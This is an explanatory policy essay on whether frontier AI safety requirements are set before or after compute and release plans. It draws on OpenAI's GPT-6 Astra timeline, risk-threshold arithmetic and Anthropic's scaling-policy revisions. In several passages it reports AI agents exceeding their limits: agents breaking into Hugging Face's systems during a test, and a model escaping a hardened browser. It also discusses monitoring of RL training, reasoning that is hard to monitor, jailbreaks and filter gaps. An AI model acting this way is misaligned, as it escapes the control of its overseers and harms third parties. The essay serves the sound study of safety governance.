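# Whether AI safety requirements are set before or after compute and capability plans

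## How safety requirements and development plans meet

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies build them, and they plan years ahead because it takes that long to secure land, electricity and chips. A developer's *development plan* is its roadmap for computing power, training runs, capability targets and release dates. A *safety requirement* is a condition that a model must meet before the developer may train it, use it internally or release it. Some requirements come from law, and many from the developers themselves. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the plan or the requirement should come first. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing what happens between ordering chips and releasing a model.

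*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is a separate figure, measured in operations per second. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, usually in a dangerous area such as breaking into computer systems. A *safeguard* is a measure that reduces risk, such as a filter against misuse, monitoring, or protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

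### From building site to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a usable example because outsiders have tracked the data centre and OpenAI has published dates for many of its safety decisions.

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The site is probably the one at Abilene, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that a second Stargate site 20 kilometres away still had no computing power running in July 2026. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives these estimates for the Abilene site:

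| Date | Buildings in operation | Power for computing equipment | Estimated cost of what is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | None (land clearing begins) | 0 MW | – |
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 (projected from the pace of building) | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

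The cost column understates the commitment at each date. In January 2026, two buildings were running, a third already had its power and cooling equipment, and a fourth had most of its chillers. Not all the money is OpenAI's. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that IT hardware typically accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion that a gigawatt of server power costs. The substation that feeds the first two buildings was there before them, in 2022.

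When construction of a computing cluster begins, the developer has no model to test and can only forecast what the model will be able to do. A safety requirement can still change almost anything at this point, including how large the cluster is, whether it is isolated from the internet and whether it is built at all.

Just before a training run starts, the developer's forecast is fairly detailed. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a developer could tell a government at that stage: the expected start and end dates, FLOP and level of capability, the make-up of the dataset, and whether the model will approach a risk threshold (a level of expected harm above which an activity is unacceptable). He argues that companies already have all this information. Outsiders can check the figures against one another using scaling laws,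 the regularities that link compute and data to a model's performance. These laws are not exact, and Belfield expects surprises during training even for the most careful developer. A requirement imposed at this stage could shrink the run, tighten security around the cluster or reserve weeks for outside testers.

Pretraining comes next, when the model learns by predicting text and other data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra's training collection held more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than a billion images, and the web crawling for it continued until about May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the first Abilene building holds about 50,000 chips. A run on more than 100,000 would therefore have needed at least two buildings, and the second began operating almost 19 months after land clearing started. During pretraining,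 a developer can test partly trained versions of the model. A requirement set at this stage can still keep certain data out of the rest of the run or improve security for the weights, but it can't recover the computing time already used. Security matters even if the developer never releases the model, because theft or a leak can make an unreleased model a public danger. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a non-binding catalogue of good practice, included risk assessment before development for this reason.

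Then the developer applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Many of these tasks involve running code and using tools, so a model that escapes its isolated environment can do damage during training. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company nonetheless stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and wrote new requirements for the training environment while the work was under way. Software that runs model-written code now needs stronger isolation. Automated monitors must watch all RL training with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.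 If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run, meant for later versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August. So requirements can still change the conditions, computing needs and timing of training at this late stage, but they do so by interrupting work in progress.

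The decisive capability evaluations of Astra came later still. On 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might have reached "Critical", its top level for cybersecurity, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 recent ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this set, against 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Developers can use such findings to target their safeguards, but nobody could have had these findings in 2024.

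Before the public gets a model, the developer's own staff use it for practical work, with access to real code and internal systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that, for Astra and similar models, the company introduced an evaluation of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that could block internal use. By November the company was describing three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Requirements at the internal stage mostly govern which staff can use the model, with which tools and under what supervision.

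At release, the remaining choices are who gets the model and what it will do for them. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and had it refuse advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing proof-of-concept attacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI also knew before release that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it released the model while still investigating the problem.

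The time available for this last round of decisions varies a lot. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and was released in March 2023, which he called a six-month delay. Astra's training data includes material from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before its release.

A developer that holds a model back at this point loses time and postpones revenue, but it can still use the data centre's chips to train or run other models. How much pressure the contracts for those chips put on safety decisions is a separate question.

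### Three kinds of rule

Safety requirements differ in what happens when a model meets the condition written into them.

Some rules require extra scrutiny of a model, usually when its training compute exceeds a set amount, called a *compute threshold*. Belfield describes such thresholds as a proxy based on what goes into a model. The developer may have to notify a government or hand over test results, but it can continue its work. These rules can apply early because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. However, compute is a weak indicator of any particular danger, and the thresholds legislators have chosen are disputed.

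Other rules require safeguards, normally once a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" may not be released until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. A developer's promise to delay if the safeguards are not ready is called an *if-then commitment*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Law has begun to require such policies while leaving much of their content to the companies. California's Senate Bill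 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

A third kind of rule requires a developer to get a *licence* from a public authority before it can lawfully train or release a model. Without such a rule, the developer may proceed unless some condition stops it. OpenAI's reviews between stages look similar from inside the company, but OpenAI gives itself permission and can change the terms.

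A rule's condition and its consequence can be combined in other ways. For example, a legislature could require developers to apply for a licence for every model above a compute threshold. It is therefore hard to judge how strict a rule is from its threshold alone.

### Which side gives way

Requirements and development plans can stand in three relations.

- **Requirements constrain the plan.** The developer settles its thresholds and the matching safeguards in advance, and the schedule moves if the safeguards are late. The UK government's catalogue has this order in view when it speaks of specifying thresholds beforehand and preparing to pause.
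- **The plan shapes the requirements.** The developer has fixed its compute and its release date, and it writes requirements that the model can meet by then.
- **Both change together.** Test results and incidents lead the developer to rewrite the requirements, and the new requirements in turn alter the schedule.

Real cases mix these relations. The Critical level was in OpenAI's rules well before Astra approached it, and reaching it brought extra monitoring and restricted access, so in that respect the requirement constrained the plan. The stricter isolation rules came in the middle of training, after an accident, and in the same August statement OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework itself. Such revision is ordinary, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. But it makes it hard to detect when a plan has shaped a requirement. An outsider who sees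 a requirement change shortly before a release cannot tell from the change alone whether new evidence or the release schedule prompted it.

The order matters because developers learn more about what they must guard against as their plans advance, but also find it harder to change course. In May 2024 a rule about the design of the Abilene cluster would have been easy to obey, but whoever wrote it would have been guessing at the abilities of a model more than two years away. The UK government had acknowledged in 2023 that a set of tests defined in advance was unlikely to catch every identified risk reliably, and it expected developers to refine their thresholds periodically. By August 2026 OpenAI could say quite precisely what it had to guard against, but it was rebuilding research systems already in use. OpenAI said this had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant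 number of Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environments.

The trade-off is milder for some requirements than for others. A developer can cut a training cluster off from the internet without forecasting exactly what the model will be able to do, but OpenAI adopted that rule only after the Hugging Face incident. Deciding which cybersecurity requests a model should refuse requires knowing much more about the model. Committing late also does not rule out a pause, since OpenAI stopped training for two weeks while the data centre was running.

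There are three broad positions on this problem. One is that developers should fix safety requirements before they settle their development plans, so that compute and release dates must fit the requirements. Another is that requirements should follow the evidence, with developers and regulators revising them as new capabilities appear. The third is that development should depend on public permission or face outright limits. On the day Astra came out, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to pause AI development, which Semafor called largely symbolic.

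## The case for setting requirements before development plans

People who want safety requirements set first point out that if a model helps someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, most of the victims will have had no part in building it and no say over when it was released. They therefore think the acceptable level of risk should depend on the harm to others, and should be the same whether the developer planned to release the model in March or September. A release date reflects the developer's contracts, revenue and competitors, none of which makes the harm less severe.

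Older hazardous industries have risk limits that don't depend on when a manufacturer plans to deliver a plane or an operator plans to start a reactor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For each nuclear plant, the UK's regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

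Developers' incentives are another reason to set requirements first. By the time a model is ready, the developer has paid for the training and knows which safeguards it has. If it only then decides how much risk is acceptable, it will probably settle on a level those safeguards can meet. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to argue in hindsight that their risks are acceptable, and they see a limit written in advance as a way to prevent this. They concede that a fixed limit creates a different temptation, to produce a low estimate of the risk. A fixed limit still helps outside auditors because they can test the estimate against it, which would achieve very little if the developer could adjust the limit to fit.

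A regulator can set requirements first and still consider costs. Many industries use two limits on risk, an approach that began with a British workplace safety law of 1974. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it was worth. A regulator could weigh a delayed launch against the risk in this middle band, but not above it. Critics find the rule vague and say it stifles innovation.

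### From a risk tolerance to a capability threshold

A risk threshold might say, for example, that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. It is the most direct way to say how much risk is too much, but nobody can run a test that returns a probability of disaster. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but a developer that writes one straight down has no way to tell how much risk it lets through. Koessler and colleagues propose to get the second from the first:

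1. Decide how much harm, at what likelihood, is unacceptable.
2. Build a *risk model*, which traces the routes from something the model can do to people getting hurt. It has to include how many people would try to misuse the model, how able they are, and how well society could defend itself.
3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit if there were no safeguards. This becomes the capability threshold.
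4. Find the safeguards that would bring the estimated risk back under the limit. These become the safety requirement.

US nuclear regulators already take a similar approach, using general safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements rather than recalculating the acceptable risk for every decision.

The first step involves choices that can change the result. The US space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It then moved to a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, about the same total. But a developer that split one danger into ten categories and applied the original limit to each would allow itself ten times the risk. The time period matters too. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit a company's business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years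 to develop and would then not be counted.

A requirement also needs a baseline. People already carry out cyberattacks, so it makes sense to measure the increase that a model causes. Koessler and colleagues want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is less clear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems. If it also includes the systems that rivals are expected to release, each company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. A developer that makes these choices after seeing its test results can pick whichever version its model passes, so a requirement set in advance has to specify the scope and the baseline as well as the number.

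Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The companies had defined capability thresholds, but based them mostly on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and much less on how likely that was. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, has also criticised companies' policies for going straight to capabilities and safeguards without first stating a tolerable level of risk. Without that step, a company's threshold for biological weapons may permit far more risk than its threshold for cyberattacks without anyone noticing. Skipping the step can also disadvantage developers, because a threshold based only on whether harm is possible will be stricter than the risk warrants if few malicious people can get access to a model or if defences are good.

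### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a regulator will tolerate a new model adding at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. Suppose also that 100 groups a year try to cause one, and that help from the model, without safeguards, raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The added risk is

100 × 1/1,000 = 1/10 a year.

(Adding up the chances slightly overstates the probability of at least one catastrophe, which is about 9.5 per cent.) To bring the added risk down from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the safeguards must stop 99.9 per cent of it.

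Now suppose that the best safeguards the developer can have ready by its launch date stop 95 per cent. The remaining risk is

1/10 × 5/100 = 1/200 a year,

which is 50 times the tolerance. Either the launch date moves or the tolerance does. The developer might try to keep the date by launching something smaller, such as a version for a few vetted customers. With safeguards of 95 per cent, that would work only if no more than two of the 100 groups could get hold of the model, and it would still mean giving up the launch in the plan.

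The regulator could decide to accept 1 in 200. But because the earlier figure was written down, the regulator would have to do so openly and explain why the public should bear 50 times as much risk as the earlier figure allowed. If nobody had set a tolerance in writing, the developer could have made the reassuring announcement that its safeguards stop 95 per cent of the danger, without anyone having to mention the remaining risk of 1 in 200.

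The same arithmetic, worked backwards, gives the capability threshold:

| Added chance of catastrophe per attempt | Added risk a year with no safeguards | Share that safeguards must stop | Risk a year if they stop 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 99% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 1 in 200 |

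A model needs safeguards only if it adds more than one in a million to the chance that an attempt succeeds. Safeguards that are 95 per cent effective are enough for models that add up to 1 in 50,000. A developer that had worked this out two years before launch would have known how much its safeguards had to improve for the model it was planning, and could have spent more on them or planned a weaker model.

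The table leaves out how anyone would recognise a model that adds one in a million. Evaluators can measure whether novices complete more steps of a laboratory procedure with a model's help than without it. Someone then has to judge how much those extra steps would help a group trying to kill people.

### If-then commitments and AI Safety Levels

METR proposed the general design for company policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version that the company has since rewritten, restates the original if-then commitment that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels.

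Anthropic organised its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more capable. Each level has a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. In the 2025 version of its policy, all of Anthropic's models had to meet at least ASL-2, whose security standard is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 requires defences against misuse that hold up under persistent attempts, and strong protection of the weights against non-state attackers. A model would need ASL-3 if, for example, it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or nuclear weapon.

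The policy also put the burden of proof on the developer. If comprehensive testing did not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. A model needed new testing when it was notably more capable than the last one tested, which Anthropic defined as four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements.

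In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each safety level before reaching it, rather than defining them all at the start. This was a compromise, since a developer has some idea of what its next generation of models will do but very little idea about the generation after that. The 2025 version of its policy committed Anthropic to describing the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. For one threshold, a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to specify later.

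A promise like this specifies that the requirement comes first, but not how far in advance. A developer could technically keep it by writing the requirement a week before training starts, when the chips are already in place and the release date is already planned.

Anthropic also gave no figure for acceptable risk. It said it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development and believed the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and advance planning. People who want a risk tolerance fixed first would be uneasy about choosing safeguards based partly on what is achievable. Still, "achievable with advance planning" is a stricter test than "achievable by launch", and a company that applied it honestly would have to start on the safeguards well before it needed them.

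### Forecasting when a threshold will arrive

A requirement can shape a development plan only if the developer knows roughly when it will apply. OpenAI (2023) listed forecasting catastrophic risks among the purposes of its first Preparedness Framework, along with tracking and evaluating them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows how forecasting might work in practice. It is a policy template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced.

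The developer first chooses benchmarks that are easy to run and sets threshold scores well below those of the leading models and human experts. Light testing is enough as long as its models stay below every threshold and the developer has not trained them specially on chemical or biological data. The developer also uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take a model past the thresholds. It can plot the results of smaller models against their training compute and extend the line. If the line crosses a threshold at less compute than the next planned run will use, the developer can expect stricter rules to apply before that run ends. METR suggests that the developer review these forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

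Once a model passes any of the scores, the developer must write a safety case before each further increase in scale. The developer must use evaluations, scaling laws and transcripts of the model at work to show that the next step will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the matching safeguards. A third party must approve the case, and development may go only as far as the approved case allows. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluations that its security is good enough for the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development until it can.

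Of the schemes described here, this one puts the requirement closest to the decision about compute. A developer following it would know how large its next run could be before starting it, and might know before ordering chips. The developer would also publish a dated plan for reaching each level of security, timed to match the capabilities it expected, so outsiders could compare its security schedule with its capability schedule.

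METR warns that the stricter half of the draft may not be adequate for companies at the frontier. The draft leaves each developer to define the dangerous thresholds and explain how it chose them, so a developer could follow every step in the right order with thresholds that don't correspond to any particular level of risk. The requirements are also stricter for some capabilities than for others. For automated AI research, the developer must have security that can hold off leading state hackers before it develops a model that reaches the threshold. For cyberattacks, it must study the possible impact before training a more capable model and then "consider" adopting requirements.

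### The Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and by December 2025 METR counted twenty signatories. Koessler and colleagues quote the central promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Taken literally, "intolerable" calls for a judgement about how much harm is too much. But the signatories can define their thresholds through model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, and most of those that published a policy chose capabilities.

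The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more exact. Developers can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for the most powerful models. For each *systemic risk* (broadly, a large-scale danger from such models), a signatory must define tiers in terms of capabilities, and may also include estimates of risk. According to the text that METR reproduces, the tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. That last condition turns Anthropic's original promise into a standing rule, because a developer must always have a tier defined beyond its current model. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. This gives an expected date for the next set of requirements, which the developer can compare with its development plan.

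OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, shows how one company applied this. It defines how severe a harm must be to fall within scope, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It also defines capability tiers. The top tier for cyberattacks covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Before testing, OpenAI sets the scores that would suggest a model had reached a new tier, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

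The method is looser about likelihood. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and considers it when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the part of the framework about accepting risk gives no figure above which the risk must be judged unacceptable. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In terms of the worked example, the company has described the catastrophe and tested the model, but has not written down a figure like the 1 in 10,000. If its safeguards were stopping 95 per cent of the risk a week before launch, its staff could not tell from that part of the framework whether 95 per cent was enough.

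### Safety cases before training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied them to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. Safety cases suit the argument for setting requirements first because, where they are mandatory, a developer must make a convincing argument for going on before it does so, whereas under a capability threshold it continues until a test result requires it to stop.

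By September 2026, OpenAI had adopted this view for reinforcement learning. In August, while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, the company ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence about alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

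Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team finishes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk. The team must respond to the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately begin pausing every affected run. The leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews.

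This is stricter than the frameworks of 2023, which let training continue unless testing raised concerns. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted, and don't cover internal or external deployment. A veto just before reinforcement learning could still prevent much harm, but it comes too late to affect how much compute the developer bought. According to Bu, reviewers use their own judgement to decide how much risk is too much.

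OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each advance in capability brings complex new behaviour. In November the company reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing model releases.

OpenAI went further at the end of that month, when its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the accompanying principle that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers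 can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as part of a common yardstick.

That choice may make it easier to set requirements before development plans, because scaling laws predict measures like perplexity better than they predict any particular dangerous skill. A developer should therefore be able to say before a training run whether the planned model will cross the threshold. The drawback is that perplexity is a very indirect measure of harm, and the industry would still have to decide which safeguards to require at which values. Altman described the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

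### Can anyone estimate the risk?

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Koessler and colleagues discuss this at length and accept much of it. Past incidents supply little data, so estimates rest on modelling and expert opinion. The probability of a rare disaster is hard to estimate in any field, and researchers do not understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack, with what resources, and where society is vulnerable. A figure such as 1 in 1,000 per attempt could easily be a guess, despite its apparent precision.

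They reply first that companies already make these judgements. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk to the public, whether or not anyone there has tried to estimate it. Omitting the estimate does not reduce the uncertainty, and it makes the decision harder for others to question.

An estimate can also be quite wrong and still be good enough to act on. If the invented figure of 1 in 1,000 were ten times too high, safeguards of 95 per cent would leave five times the tolerated risk, and the launch should still wait. The figure would have to be 50 times too high before the original date became acceptable. But that margin helps only when the estimates fall clearly on one side of the tolerance. If credible experts differ by a factor of a thousand, as they well might about a new kind of catastrophe, the calculation will not settle whether to delay the launch.

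Better methods can narrow the range somewhat. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into stages, from the idea to the release of the weapon, and asking different assessors how much a model would help with each one. This makes the question more manageable, and it makes it harder for a developer to steer the total towards a convenient answer, because no single assessor produces it. Regulators could bring in outside assessors, demand the reasoning behind a company's figures, or make their own estimates.

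For now, though, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which they can test with much less uncertainty. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the original case. An error in the risk estimate carries over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to see. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a threshold even if the estimates suggest it permits too much risk, provided the capability brings large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company under pressure to launch can usually find reasons to distrust an estimate that would delay it.

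The case for setting requirements first is stronger for requirements that don't depend on risk estimates. A regulator can decide in advance which harms count, what to compare them with, and who has to prove what. It can also require that there always be a threshold the model has not yet reached. Each of these decisions removes a choice that a developer might otherwise make after seeing its test results, a few weeks before launch.

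Choosing the tolerance would be difficult even with perfect data. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges across other industries from one in a million to one in a hundred billion a year. Regulators have mostly copied figures from one another, and AI has no obviously similar industry to copy from. Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to start the public debate early, while there is time to have it properly. They also want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates. Incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supply such data, but only after developers have built models capable of causing them.

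## The case for revising requirements as capabilities arrive

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the policy's central if-then commitment, which had required the company to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell short. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long defence of it the same day. He had worked with METR on the original idea, so he was criticising a design he had helped to create. He had also worked full-time since January 2025 at Anthropic, which found that design burdensome.

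Karnofsky says he wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to bring people closer to agreement about how dangerous the models were. A voluntary pause, he says, was never their main purpose. He thinks the rigid parts of the old policy had begun to work against those three aims.

### Safeguards for models nobody has built

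Karnofsky thinks developers can say little now about what protections much more capable models will need at levels above ASL-3. To him, a list of required measures makes sense at ASL-3 because Anthropic has those measures in place and knows how they work. Some risks from misaligned models may not appear until the models are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study or fix beforehand.

Anthropic's corrections to its safety policy give some support to revising requirements as capabilities arrive. According to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance in 2024 because its most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It had been testing models every three months, and found that running evaluations so often was getting in the way of improving them. It had also set a threshold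 for models that could replicate and adapt on their own, but later decided that models at the level it first considered would not need ASL-3 safeguards.

But Anthropic made all these corrections while keeping its if-then commitment. The corrections show that a developer will get details wrong, which is a reason to leave the details open but not to drop the promise to wait.

### Where the old policy directed effort

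Karnofsky's best evidence for the old policy is that, he believes, Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse) for chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something like it. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous exchanges, largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams had to build the filters into the product, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partner companies to run the same ones. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and a publicly declared goal helped settle the arguments. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

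A later disclosure is a reason for caution about this success, because it shows that filters that resist jailbreaks well can still leave a gap elsewhere. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. As a result, the company revised its past risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

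Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its network. He considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that they drew attention away from duller work that would have made the whole company more secure. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard that Anthropic would probably have met without the new limits.

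The next levels were even harder to meet. People at Anthropic generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI research. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. He cites the research organisation RAND, which concluded that its highest security level was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to him, staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement did not apply soon.

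He concludes that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals. This is sensible advice about motivating staff, but the old requirements also specified when the company should stop. A safeguard that is out of reach makes a poor target for next year's work, but the public may still need it before the company builds the model.

### When a finding becomes expensive

The old policy would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow.

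In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for automated AI research, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this judgment on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Its new policy attaches monitoring, security research and outside scrutiny to this threshold, but no automatic halt. The declaration is what one would expect from Karnofsky's argument, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had other reasons to tell investors about risks.

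The declaration may also have come late. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Making such a finding less burdensome may make it easier for a company to announce, but the announcement may still come late.

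Another way to deal with the temptation is to let someone who has nothing to lose from the finding make it. Karnofsky wants more outside review but considers it experimental. Qualified reviewers with no ties to Anthropic are hard to find, and the company would have little recourse against one who used confidential information to judge it unreasonably.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky's argument differs from ordinary complaints about red tape mainly because of what he calls the grey zone. A developer enters it when it can no longer make a good case that a risk is low, and leaves it only when it can convince other people that the risk is high. He once expected a fairly clear line between the two, but now expects Anthropic to spend a long time in the grey zone.

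His example is ASL-3, a set of protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

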